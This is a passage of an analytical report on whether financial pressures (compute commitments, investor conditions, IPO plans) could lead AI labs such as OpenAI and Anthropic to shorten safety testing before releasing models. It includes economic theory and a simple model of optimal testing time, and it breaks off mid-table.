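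Anthropic's later bills are harder to cover. After subtracting the $70.7 billion from the $451.6 billion, it has $381 billion to pay in the 39 months to the end of 2030, or about $117 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Its prospectus says it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. This gives Anthropic a reason to keep producing better models for years, but a month's delay to a model would do much less damage than failing to produce it at all.

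OpenAI has less financial room, because its $60 billion a year for Oracle comes to $164 million a day, while its total revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $109 million a day. It can pay Oracle if revenue triples in 2027, as it forecasts. Rolfes cites reports that people inside OpenAI disagreed over whether it could pay for its compute contracts if growth did not pick up again. Altman and the finance chief, Sarah Friar, jointly called those reports "ridiculous".

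A company that expects to grow this fast can lose more from a delay than the first month's sales. Tripling in a year means growing by about 9.6% a month. If all of OpenAI's growth slipped by a month, its 2027 revenue would be about $96 billion instead of $105 billion. That $9 billion difference is nearly half of the $20 billion OpenAI was seeking in its autumn funding round. This is close to a worst case, since delaying one model would not hold back sales of everything else. OpenAI also probably has enough cash to absorb the loss. Still, the possible loss gives OpenAI a stronger financial reason than Anthropic has to keep its launches on time.

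### When a lab has too little compute

A shortage of compute can delay a model's release. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its ability to deploy models depends on getting enough compute, and that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sell AI products that compete with Anthropic's and run on the same machines.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company has to reserve compute years before it knows how much it can sell. If it reserves too little, customers go to competitors, and if it reserves too much, it may not earn enough to pay for it. He said Anthropic plans for slow growth, around the 10th percentile of what it thinks could happen. A lab that plans this way will usually run short of compute, because growth will usually exceed the plan. Anthropic's revenue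 in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, and Parekh describes the company as "scrambling" for compute when it turned to SpaceX, a direct rival.

OpenAI had the same trouble in 2025. When it released GPT-4.5 that February, only subscribers to its $200-a-month plan got the model at first. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had wanted to include the $20 plan but was "out of GPUs", the chips that run most AI models. The $20 subscribers waited about a week. In March, OpenAI delayed its new image generator for free users because of high demand, and a few days later Altman warned that capacity problems would delay other releases. Anthropic also rationed access, adding weekly limits in August for heavy users of Claude Code, its programming tool.

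A compute shortage can also lead a lab to discontinue a product. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025, after releasing a much cheaper model that it said performed about as well or better. In March 2026 it announced that it would close Sora, its video app, and linked the decision to growing demand for compute.

In most of these cases, the launch went ahead, but the shortage limited who could use the model or how much they could use it. The waits were short and came after OpenAI had decided the model was ready, so they didn't give testers extra time to stop a bad launch. Starting with fewer users limits the harm from a fault that testers missed. But a shortage also makes every chip more valuable, which encourages a lab to use its capacity for whatever earns the most.

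The shortage may be easing. In early December 2026, The Information reported unsold servers and falling rental rates. If that continues, labs will less often have to hold models back for lack of machines. But they will still owe the minimums they agreed to when compute was scarce, and will find it harder to rent out the capacity they don't use.

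## What conditions have investors set, and do any concern releases?

None of the investor conditions described below sets a date for releasing a model in its published terms. The conditions depend on how a lab is organized, whether it sells shares to the public, how many chips it has running or, in one small case, how much it earns. But Amazon kept part of its agreement with OpenAI secret, and that part could have concerned a product.

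Almost all of these conditions apply to OpenAI. They could still affect its releases indirectly, because a lab that misses a condition has to find the money elsewhere.

### SoftBank's deadline

In March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to arrange up to $40 billion for OpenAI in two payments. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) gives the terms. The first payment, $10 billion, was due in April. The second was due in December and would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI completed a "recapitalization" by the end of 2025, or in certain circumstances by early 2026. Otherwise it would be $10 billion.

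OpenAI began as a nonprofit and had raised money through a for-profit subsidiary, which limited how much investors could earn and did not give them ordinary shares. It wanted a recapitalization, a change in who owns what in a company, so that it could raise more. In a December 2024 blog post quoted by Fortune (2024), OpenAI wrote that investors putting in so much money "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

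Press accounts of the SoftBank deal describe a drop from $30 billion to $20 billion, which is hard to square with an agreement for $40 billion. The difference comes from syndication, which means passing part of an investment on to others. SoftBank planned to pass on up to $10 billion of the $40 billion, so its own share was $30 billion. If OpenAI missed the deadline, SoftBank would still owe a second payment of $10 billion and could not reduce it by bringing in others. With the first $10 billion, that makes $20 billion. (SoftBank in fact passed on $2.5 billion of the first payment, so its own minimum was nearer $17.5 billion.)

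OpenAI could also have sought other investors to fill the gap, according to *OpenAI finalizes $40 billion funding at $300 billion value* (Ghaffary, 2025). So missing the deadline would have cost it up to $20 billion, or about $10 billion if the co-investors had still invested.

OpenAI finished the recapitalization in October 2025, two months early. Its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholder returns. OpenAI also agreed on safety terms with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Microsoft (2025) valued its stake of roughly 27% in the new company at about $135 billion.

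SoftBank then paid its remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). Other investors wanted more than the $10 billion set aside for them and contributed $11 billion, which took the total to $41 billion.

OpenAI had roughly $25 billion in cash at the end of 2025, and SoftBank had paid in $22.5 billion five days earlier. If SoftBank had paid only $10 billion, OpenAI would have started 2026 with about $12.5 billion. That would have lasted a little over three months at the $45 billion OpenAI expects to burn in 2026, or $3.75 billion a month. It could probably have raised money elsewhere, since investors had promised it $122 billion by March, but it would have had much less time to negotiate.

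### The 2024 investors' way out

OpenAI had already promised to restructure when it raised $6.6 billion from an earlier group of investors in October 2024. Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reported that these investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not finish converting to a for-profit structure within two years. The Peak, citing documents seen by the New York Times, reported that the investment would turn into debt instead. Either way, OpenAI would have owed money that it could otherwise keep. The 2025 recapitalization came about a year before this deadline.

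Thrive Capital, one of the investors in that round, also had the option to invest another $1 billion in 2025 at the same valuation if OpenAI reached an undisclosed revenue goal, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain*. This is the published term most closely related to model releases, because a new model can raise revenue.

The prospect of a billion dollars from Thrive at the 2024 share price gave OpenAI little reason to hurry. The 2024 round valued OpenAI at $157 billion, while SoftBank's deal a few months later valued it at $260 billion before the new money. By then, the shares Thrive would have received for its billion dollars were worth about $1.7 billion, so OpenAI would have raised more by selling them to somebody else.

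### Amazon's $35 billion

Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. It had to invest $15 billion on 31 March and could invest the other $35 billion at any time. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), it would have to invest the $35 billion if OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States. That obligation would lapse if Amazon had not paid by the end of 2028.

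The contract, published as Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), required Amazon to pay within five business days of hearing from OpenAI that a "Mandatory Funding Event" had occurred. Amazon blacked out the definition of that event, so the milestones are not public. It also blacked out the definition of a "Specified Event" and two conditions under the heading "Commercial Agreements".

Before the companies signed, The Information reported that the $35 billion could depend on an IPO or on artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI that matches human abilities. Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that AGI was not involved, but the remark doesn't rule out a payment that starts when OpenAI reaches AGI.

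An AGI milestone would not necessarily require a release, since OpenAI could show Amazon an unreleased model. The undisclosed commercial conditions seem more likely to include a launch date. On the day they signed the investment deal, the companies also agreed to build a service for running AI agents on Amazon's cloud, and OpenAI expected it to launch within a few months. Amazon's money may have depended on that service, which would have given OpenAI a financial reason to launch it on time. This is a guess, but the contract does link the two deals by ending Amazon's obligation to invest if the collaboration agreement ends.

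Amazon paid in full anyway, investing $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the last $21.3 billion in July. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* notes that OpenAI had not gone public and that Amazon did not explain why it had paid.

张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic* cites a Financial Times report that neither trigger had been met. The newspaper's sources said Amazon agreed to pay the full amount only after OpenAI renegotiated its cloud contract with Microsoft in April. Microsoft had considered suing over the Amazon deal, and the new contract removed that obstacle. Amazon may also have thought the shares were cheap, because its deal had fixed their price in February and OpenAI was seeking a much higher valuation by September.

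Amazon has also promised Anthropic up to $33 billion and had paid $18 billion of it by the end of July, according to 张. Even if the remaining $15 billion depends on some target, it is only about 6% of the roughly $240 billion Anthropic had after its IPO, so the risk of losing it would give Anthropic little reason to rush a model.

### Microsoft's AGI clause

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI contained a different kind of condition, which OpenAI stood to gain from meeting. Microsoft had invested in return for rights to OpenAI's technology, but those rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause back to 2019.

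OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition is too vague for a contract worth billions, so under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

Under a new agreement that came with the October 2025 recapitalization, an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI, but its share of OpenAI's revenue would still end once the panel verified that OpenAI had reached AGI.

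OpenAI and Microsoft removed that last link in April 2026. OpenAI now has to share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of what its technology can do. Directions on Microsoft (2026) and Willison both read this as the end of the AGI clause.

While it lasted, the clause gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early, but OpenAI could have done so without releasing anything. The $100 billion test might have encouraged it to sell its best models, since sales are good evidence of earning power. But OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025, so launching one model a month earlier would hardly have been enough to meet the test.

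### Money tied to chips

Nvidia and AMD both linked money to how much computing capacity OpenAI deployed. Nvidia announced in September 2025 that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in stages, as OpenAI deployed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia would make the first investment when the first gigawatt was deployed, which was planned for the second half of 2026. The companies had signed a letter of intent and still had to agree on a binding contract.

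In February 2026, Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI's new funding round alongside Amazon and SoftBank, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). This investment replaced the larger staged plan.

AMD's deal, announced in October 2025, gives OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns the warrants in stages as it deploys 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, with the first gigawatt planned for the second half of 2026. AMD's share price must also reach certain targets, up to $600 for the last stage. At that price, the 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion.

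OpenAI can meet a capacity target without releasing a new model, because it can use the chips to run an old one or to train one that it never releases. Finishing a data center also depends on builders, power companies and chip deliveries, and testing a model less doesn't speed up any of them. Capacity targets probably affect releases mainly through their cost, because a lab that takes on more capacity has to earn more to pay for it.

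### How SoftBank borrowed to pay OpenAI

In February 2026, SoftBank promised OpenAI another $30 billion. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) lists three installments of $10 billion each, due on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October. Unlike the 2025 deal, this one did not require OpenAI to restructure or reach a milestone by a deadline.

These payments help complete the earlier estimate of OpenAI's runway. By the end of July, Amazon had paid $50 billion and SoftBank $20 billion, so at least $70 billion of the $122 billion round had arrived. Adding the $25 billion OpenAI had at the end of 2025 and the $11 billion from the autumn round, then subtracting the $45 billion burned in 2026, leaves about $61 billion at the end of 2026. That would last 18 months at OpenAI's expected 2027 burn. SoftBank's October payment would extend the runway to 21 months, and any money from Nvidia and the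 other investors would extend it further.

SoftBank borrowed much of the money it invested in OpenAI. In March it arranged a $40 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan meant to last until the borrower finds longer-term funding. SoftBank's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) gives the repayment date as 25 March 2027. SoftBank did not pledge its OpenAI shares or anything else as security.

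SoftBank then tried to borrow $10 billion against its OpenAI shares. At OpenAI's March valuation, its whole stake was nominally worth about $110 billion, according to The Next Web's *SoftBank wants to borrow $10 billion against its OpenAI stake*. But the shares had no market price, and lenders couldn't agree on what they were worth. SoftBank cut its request to as little as $6 billion in May, but the talks still stalled. *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July SoftBank again asked for $10 billion and offered to repay the loan itself if the shares did not cover it.

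After an IPO, lenders could see what OpenAI's shares were worth every day, and SoftBank could sell some of its shares to repay its debts once any restrictions on early sales had ended. SoftBank therefore has good reason to want OpenAI to go public soon. OpenAI would want strong products and fast growth to show investors before an IPO, which could make it more eager to release a model.

So far OpenAI hasn't given way to this pressure. In September Altman said it would not go public in 2026 because it was dealing with safety concerns. SoftBank, OpenAI's largest outside financial backer, badly wanted it to go public. SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% on the following Monday, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). Safety may not have been the only reason for the delay, since OpenAI also gave investors a much lower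 run-rate figure that month.

SoftBank was already moving to longer-term debt by then. It had taken out an $11.87 billion two-year loan and said it would repay the remaining $25.9 billion of the bridge loan on 15 September, six months early. It had also been considering a large bond sale since August, and by late September it planned to sell about $11 billion of bonds maturing in 3.5 to 7.5 years, partly to fund its October payment to OpenAI. 虎嗅网's *软银拟发行超110亿美元债券，为10月到期的OpenAI投资款筹资* (2026) reports that the yield under discussion for the dollar bonds was 9% to 10%, or roughly $1 billion a year in interest. The article describes this as paying extra to buy time until OpenAI goes public. SoftBank still wants an IPO, but it no longer needs one by March 2027 to repay the bridge loan.

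### Could a condition still move a release?

The table lists the conditions by date.

| Investor | What it governs | Trigger | Deadline | At stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, from 2019 | Technology rights, later also revenue sharing | AGI | None | Microsoft's rights and revenue share | Ended April 2026 |
| Investors in the October 2024 round | Corporate form | Change to a for-profit structure | October 2026 | $6.6 billion | Met October 2025 |
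| Thrive, October 2024 | Revenue | Undisclosed revenue goal | 2025 | Option to invest $1 billion | Unclear |
| SoftBank, March 2025 | Corporate form | Recapitalization | End of 2025, or early 2026 in some cases | $10 to $20 billion | Met October 2025, paid in December |
| Nvidia, September 2025 | Deployed capacity | Each gigawatt in service | First gigawatt planned for late 2026 | Up to $100 billion | Replaced by a $30 billion investment |
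| AMD, October 2025 | Deployed capacity and AMD's share price | Gigawatts in service and price targets | First gigawatt planned for late 2026 | Up to 160 million AMD shares | Runs over several years |
| Amazon, February 2026 | Stock-market listing and secret milestones | Either one | End of 2028 | $35 billion | Paid by July 2026, neither trigger reported met |
| SoftBank, February 2026 | Payment dates only | None | April, July and October 2026 | $30 billion | First two tranches paid, money sought for the third |

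Several investors were more flexible than their terms suggested. Amazon paid before it had to, Nvidia replaced its plan with a simpler one, and Microsoft gave up the AGI clause. A lab about to miss a condition can therefore try to renegotiate instead of rushing to meet it. Renegotiating is easier when investors are eager to buy the lab's shares, as they were for most of this period. By autumn 2026 OpenAI was struggling to fill a $20 billion round, so new investors could insist on stricter terms.

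The 2025 restructuring deadline put the most obvious pressure on OpenAI, but the work it created was mostly for lawyers, directors and public officials, not the people who test models. It could have affected releases if OpenAI had expected to miss it, because OpenAI would then have needed up to $20 billion from other investors, and a successful new model would have helped to persuade them. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, between signing the SoftBank deal and completing the recapitalization. But it released several models that year, so the timing is weak evidence of why it chose that month.

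The deadline may also have weakened OpenAI's position in its talks with Microsoft. There is some evidence for this, since the agreement in which Microsoft supported the recapitalization also contained OpenAI's $250 billion cloud commitment. But OpenAI also gained the freedom to buy compute elsewhere, and it might have accepted the same commitment without a deadline. If the deadline did lead to a larger compute bill, it also made delay somewhat more expensive for OpenAI, as described in the last section.

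If OpenAI's leaders considered the deadline at all when planning a release, it may instead have made them more careful, because the restructuring needed official approval. While the attorneys general were deciding whether to accept it, a dangerous or embarrassing launch could have harmed OpenAI far more than a late one.

Ghaffary reports that the SoftBank deal gave OpenAI an incentive to restructure quickly, but doesn't connect it to any model. Axios comes closer to making such a connection. Its account of the 2024 round describes increasing arguments inside OpenAI about speed and safety, and senior staff leaving amid reports of a clash between product and safety teams. OpenAI denied that it was giving safety a lower priority. The arguments had been growing for ten months before the round closed, so the round's two-year deadline can't have started them, although the wider effort to attract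 investors may have made them worse.

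## By what mechanism could a shortage of money shorten testing?

No investor condition made public so far sets a launch date for a model, so a shortage of money would have to shorten testing indirectly. Economists have described four ways this could happen, though they weren't writing about AI labs. Investors may pay in stages and want to see progress before each payment. Managers may favor work whose results investors can see. Owners of a company close to bankruptcy may gamble, because other people will bear much of any loss. And staff who are about to sell shares may care more about this spring's share price than next year's.

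### Money that arrives in stages

Venture capitalists, who invest in young private companies, rarely hand over all their money at once. They invest at fairly well-defined stages, under contracts that cover the amount and timing of the money (Sahlman, 1990, *The Structure and Governance of Venture-Capital Organizations*). *Team Production in Venture Capital Investing* says they invest only enough for the company to reach its next milestone. That milestone might be a demonstration of the technology or a successful product introduction (Fluck, Garrison and Myers, 2005, *Venture Capital Contracting and Syndication*).

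There is good evidence that investors use this arrangement to keep companies under review. *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) studied a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies and found that investors checked on them periodically and kept the option to stop funding those with little chance of going public. Investors checked more often in industries with heavy research spending and few physical assets, which is a fair description of a lab that rents its data centers.

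Investors have good reason to want that option, because founders will usually keep spending other people's money as long as there is any chance of success. But the option also gives founders a reason to make short-term performance look better than it is, so that investors don't close the project. Cornelli and Yosha (2003), in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, call this window dressing. Fluck and colleagues write that when existing investors decline to join a later round, other investors take it as a bad sign, and the company usually shuts down.

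Investors in Larch, the imaginary small lab, owe it a last tranche of $60 million only if its revenue doubles within a year, from $100 million to $200 million. Its existing products bring in $12 million a month, or $144 million over the year, and a new model would add $8 million a month. If Larch launches the model on 1 June, seven months of extra sales add $56 million, bringing the year's revenue to exactly $200 million.

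Training finishes on 20 April, so Larch has six weeks for testing. If the testers ask for two more weeks and get them, the new model earns only $52 million by the end of the year, Larch misses its target by $4 million, and the investors can keep their $60 million.

If Larch misses the target, it can still offer the shares to another buyer. If that buyer pays $6 a share instead of $9, Larch raises $40 million instead of $60 million. The $20 million difference is still five times the sales it lost by waiting.

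Large labs usually face a vaguer version of this. They know they will need another funding round, but not exactly what will persuade investors to join it. A lab with no fixed target is less likely to lose a whole payment over a two-week delay, though any week of delay might lower its share price in the next round a little.

### Results that investors can see

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed why managers may try to make their companies' results look better even though investors presumably know that companies do this.

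In Stein's model, a company can raise this year's earnings by giving up a larger amount next year, for example by spending less on looking after its customers. Investors see the earnings but not how the company produced them. They assume that every company inflates its earnings somewhat and discount them accordingly. If a manager doesn't inflate earnings, investors still discount them, and the company looks worse than it is. So managers keep inflating earnings, even though this fools nobody and loses their companies money.

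The damage depends on how much managers care about the current share price and how much investors read into current earnings. Stein writes π for the fraction of their shares that managers will sell soon. Let α be the amount by which investors raise their forecast for every future year when this year's earnings rise by $1, and d the yearly return they require. Managers will then boost this year's earnings until the last extra dollar costs next year's earnings

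(1 + d)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/d).

If d is 10% and managers don't plan to sell any shares (π = 0), this comes to $1.10, which is a sensible trade. If they plan to sell a tenth of their shares and α is 0.5, they will give up $1.83 next year for a dollar now. If they plan to sell a fifth, they will give up $2.75.

Stein also interprets π as a measure of how short of cash a company is. A company with little spare cash has to sell new shares to pay for its plans, so its managers have to worry about the share price.

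Pre-release testing fits this model well. Investors can see a launch and the revenue that follows, but until something goes wrong they can't easily tell four weeks of red-teaming from eight. If they assume that every lab hurries a little, a lab that tests thoroughly gets no credit for it and has fewer sales to show. Stein expects managers to spare investments that show up clearly in the accounts, such as factories. Publishing how long the testers searched, and how, would help by making testing more visible to investors.

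He also warns against applying the argument to start-ups too readily. When a company's future depends on a product that doesn't exist yet, its current earnings tell investors very little, so α is low and there is not much point in inflating them. Stein passes on a joke among stock analysts that nobody worries about a high-tech start-up's earnings until they turn positive. (Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026.)

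Investors may also judge a lab on growth rather than earnings. Aghion and Stein (2008) model a firm that divides its effort between growth and profit margins, and suggest that investors change which of the two they emphasize. A lab has a reason to launch early when investors want growth, but if they want profit, it might be in less of a hurry to launch yet employ fewer testers.

A rich parent company can protect a lab from this by paying its bills, which lowers π. But Stein points out that a parent can also make matters worse if investors watch its earnings closely, because it may cut the research unit's spending to improve them. Google's AI researchers don't have to impress new investors, but their company reports earnings every quarter.

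### Owners with little left to lose

In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) asked why large companies don't borrow nearly all the money they need. Part of their answer was that an owner with a tiny stake and huge debts would take reckless risks, because the owner would keep most of the gain if a gamble paid off, while the lenders would bear most of the loss if it failed. They compared this to playing poker with borrowed money when you can lose only a small stake of your own.

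Suppose a lab owes its lenders $200 million and has a model that may have a serious fault. The lab will be worth $220 million if it tests the model properly. If it launches the model now, it has a 50% chance of being worth $300 million and a 50% chance of a failure that leaves it worth $60 million.

| | Company's value | Lenders get | Owners get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test first | $220 million | $200 million | $20 million |
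| Launch now, goes well | $300 million | $200 million | $100 million |
| Launch now, fails | $60 million | $60 million | Nothing |
| Launch now, on average | $180 million | $130 million | $50 million |

Launching now makes the company worth $40 million less on average, but the owners expect to gain $30 million because the lenders lose $70 million.

Lenders can anticipate this, so Jensen and Meckling expect them to charge more for the loan or limit what the company may do, with the owners bearing the cost either way. But to protect themselves completely, lenders would need terms covering almost everything the company does.

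People harmed by a faulty model are less able to protect themselves than the lab's lenders, because they never agreed to lend it anything. The legal economist Steven Shavell argued that a company will disregard any liability greater than its assets. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies this argument to small companies that sell AI legal advice, and concludes that they probably don't take full account of the harm they could do to users. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists judgment-proofness and financial distress among the things that can distort how much care a company takes.

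OpenAI had no debt in June 2026, so it had no lenders who would bear part of the losses if it took a risk that failed. But if it went bankrupt, its cloud suppliers could lose payments it had promised them for years ahead, and people with claims against it might not get paid either.

### Staff waiting to sell their shares

Founders and employees of a private company often hold shares or options that they can't easily turn into cash. Fluck and colleagues note that founders' shares are hard to sell until someone buys the company or it goes public, and that employees typically receive options that they earn gradually.

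Suppose a Larch engineer owns 10,000 shares and the company has arranged a share sale for May. Launching a model before the sale would raise that month's share price by $1. But it would mean less testing, which would lower each share's long-run value by 50 cents on average.

If she plans to sell 1,000 shares, she gains $1,000 in May and expects to lose $4,500 on the 9,000 she keeps, so she should want more testing. If she plans to sell 5,000, she gains $5,000 and expects to lose $2,500 on the rest. She expects to benefit from the early launch if she sells more than a third of her shares. The fraction an employee plans to sell plays the same role here as π does in Stein's model.

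Although engineers usually don't choose the launch date, testers decide which odd results are worth following up, and managers decide whether to give the testers another week.

An IPO can ease this pressure as well as create it. Companies often bar staff from selling shares for some months after a listing, so staff would still hold theirs if a fault were found in that time. After that they can sell on any trading day, so any single launch matters less.

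### A simple model of testing time

These pressures can act on the same launch. A small mathematical model with invented numbers illustrates how they add up, but it does not estimate how long any real lab spends on testing.

The mechanism is based on an older problem in software engineering. In 1979 Goel and Okumoto proposed that testers find faults at a rate proportional to the number still hidden, so they find many in the first weeks and fewer and fewer later. *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) derives the number found after time *t* as *a*(1 − exp(−*bt*)), where *a* is the number of faults in the program and *b* measures the speed of testing.

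Goel and Okumoto then worked out when to release the program. Fixing a fault after release costs more than fixing it during testing, but testing costs money and delays the release. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) recounts their finding that the cheapest choice is not to test at all if testing or delay is expensive enough.

For an AI lab, suppose that the chance of a harmful failure falls in the same way as the number of hidden faults. After T weeks of testing, it is

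p0 · exp(−kT),

where p0 is the chance without any testing and k is the speed at which testing reduces it. If the failure happens, the lab bears a loss L. Each week of delay costs it g in lost revenue, r in ground lost to rivals and f in damage to its funding. The compute bill has no term of its own, because the lab pays it whether or not it launches. The total cost the lab expects is

p0 · L · exp(−kT) + (g + r + f) · T.

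More testing lowers the first part and raises the second. The lab should stop when another week would save only as much as it costs. Setting the derivative to zero gives

k · p0 · L · exp(−kT) = g + r + f,

and solving for T gives the best testing time from the lab's point of view:

T* = (1/k) · ln(k · p0 · L / (g + r + f)).

If a week of delay costs more than k · p0 · L, the formula gives a negative number, so the lab does no testing, as in Goel and Okumoto's result.

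If p0 is 0.2, an untested model has a 20% chance of a harmful failure, and if k is 0.2 a week, testing halves the remaining chance about every 3.5 weeks. In this example L is $10 billion and g is $50 million, about a fifteenth of OpenAI's weekly revenue in the third quarter of 2026. With no damage from rivals or to funding (r = f = 0), k · p0 · L is $400 million and T* is 5 × ln(400/50), or 10.4 weeks. By then the chance of failure has fallen to 2.5%. The first week of testing saves the lab an expected $363 million, while the eleventh saves $49 million, just less than the $50 million it costs.

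Suppose each week of delay also does $100 million of damage to the lab's funding. The weekly cost then triples to $150 million, T* falls to 4.9 weeks, and the chance of failure at launch triples to 7.5%.

If delay costs $100 million a week, a ten-week delay during a $20 billion funding round would have to lower the share price by 5%, costing the existing owners about $1 billion. A 5% change is plausible, since OpenAI cut its asking valuation by about 11% in autumn 2026, but nobody has shown that delaying a model would cause one.

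Losing ground to rivals has the same effect in the formula. If r were $100 million and f were zero, T* would also be 4.9 weeks. We therefore can't tell from a short testing period alone which pressure caused it.

### When the lab may go bankrupt anyway

Suppose the lab also has a 50% chance of going bankrupt whether or not this model fails. If it would have gone bankrupt anyway, its owners lose everything regardless, and a harmful failure costs them nothing extra. Their expected loss if the model fails therefore drops from $10 billion to $5 billion.

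Halving L shortens testing by (1/k) · ln 2, or 3.5 weeks, provided testing would otherwise have lasted at least that long. For the lab with funding pressure, T* falls from 4.9 weeks to 1.4 and the chance of failure at launch rises to 15%, while the harm a failure would do to people stays the same.

This effect alone could shorten testing by at most 3.5 weeks. That figure assumes that the owners care fully about the revenue and funding they lose by waiting. If they also discounted those by half, because they might lose that money in a bankruptcy too, T* would not change. Sales come within weeks of a launch while lawsuits can take years, so owners who expect financial trouble will probably discount the lawsuits more.

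### What the model leaves out

*A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) lists the assumptions behind Goel and Okumoto's curve, including that each fault is equally easy to find throughout testing and that engineers fix it instantly and perfectly. But a fix to an AI model can cause new faults, and some faults may never show up in testing, however long it lasts.

Testers may also find little at first and speed up as they learn where to look. *Improving the Testability of Object-oriented Software during Testing and Debugging Processes* (2013) describes S-shaped curves for this pattern. A third possibility is a power law, in which later testing helps more than the exponential curve suggests. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses a power law to model how accidents become rarer as a developer adds safety-training data.

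The table gives T* for all three. Testers take five weeks to find an average fault in both the exponential and S-shaped versions, and the power law initially reduces the risk as fast as the exponential version does.

| How the risk falls | No funding pressure | f = $100 million | Same f and a 50% chance of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10.4 weeks | 4.9 weeks | 1.4 weeks |
| S-shaped | 10.5 weeks | 6.6 weeks | None |
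| Power law | 9.1 weeks | 3.2 weeks | 0.8 weeks |

Testing gets shorter in every row, though by different amounts. With the S-shaped curve, testing time shrinks least at first and then falls sharply, because a lab that can't afford the slow early weeks never reaches the useful later ones.

The formula also gives every week of delay the same cost. But a funding condition can make one week extremely expensive, as it did for Larch. A lab in that position would probably test up to the deadline and then launch.

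Real labs also don't know p0 or k, and testing is partly how they find out. If testers discover something alarming in week four, a sensible lab will keep testing regardless of its original schedule. A lab can also hire more testers. If that doubled k to 0.4, the lab with funding pressure would test for 4.2 weeks instead of 4.9, and its chance of failure would fall from 7.5% to 3.75%. But a lab short of money may struggle to pay the extra testers.

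The largest omission is harm to other people, because L covers only the lab's own losses. Suppose a failure did $50 billion of harm in total and the lab bore $10 billion of it. Even with no shortage of money, the best testing time for the lab would be 10.4 weeks, while the best for everyone would be 18.4 weeks. Tsoy reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument: a company that supplies a model to other businesses may invest too little in safety because those businesses don't pay it for the full benefit. His analysis covers everyday problems such as toxic answers and bad advice, and excludes catastrophes.

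### A failed launch can also cost a lab its funding

A lab that depends on investors has more to lose from a bad launch than one that doesn't. Investors who would punish a delay might punish a disastrous launch much more, and if existing investors pull out, others are likely to stay away. A shortage of money therefore raises L as well as f.

Customers might leave as well. Jensen and Meckling give the example of computer makers in the 1970s. Customers relied on these companies for repairs and new software, so they had to worry about whether the companies would survive. Businesses that build their products on a lab's models have the same worry. Jensen and Meckling also point out that managers may avoid risks that would benefit the owners, because managers could lose their jobs in a bankruptcy.

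The risk of losing funding after a failure could completely cancel the effect of funding pressure. T* depends on the ratio of L to the weekly cost of delay. In the example, funding pressure tripled the weekly cost, from $50 million to $150 million. If a failure would also do $20 billion of damage to the lab's funding, L triples to $30 billion, and T* goes back up to 10.4 weeks. Needing investors shortens testing only if it raises the cost of delay by a larger proportion than the cost of failure.

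A lab with a year or two of cash and a good reputation may well not shorten testing, because a faulty release could drive investors away. This deterrent is much weaker for a lab that expects to run out of money unless the launch succeeds, since a failed launch would leave it little worse off than no launch. It also depends on investors learning of the failure before they pay. If Larch launches in June, collects its last $60 million in January and discovers the fault in March, the investors can't take their money back.

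## Have labs moved releases or cut testing for the sake of money?

OpenAI has launched models after less testing than some of its staff wanted, and in December 2025 its executives overruled employees who asked to delay a launch. The insiders who described these launches in published accounts blamed competitors, customer demand or a fixed launch date, and none mentioned a funding round.

### Do releases cluster around funding rounds?

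If labs timed releases to please investors, major models would tend to come out shortly before the labs asked for money, and at first sight they do. The table lists OpenAI's and Anthropic's funding rounds of $3 billion or more since the start of 2024 and their steps towards an IPO, each with a major release close to it. It leaves out investments by a single supplier, such as Amazon's in Anthropic.

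| Financing step | Date | Major release close to it | Timing of the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, $6.6 billion round | 2 October 2024 | o1-preview, 12 September | 20 days before |
| Anthropic, $3.5 billion round | 3 March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February | 7 days before |
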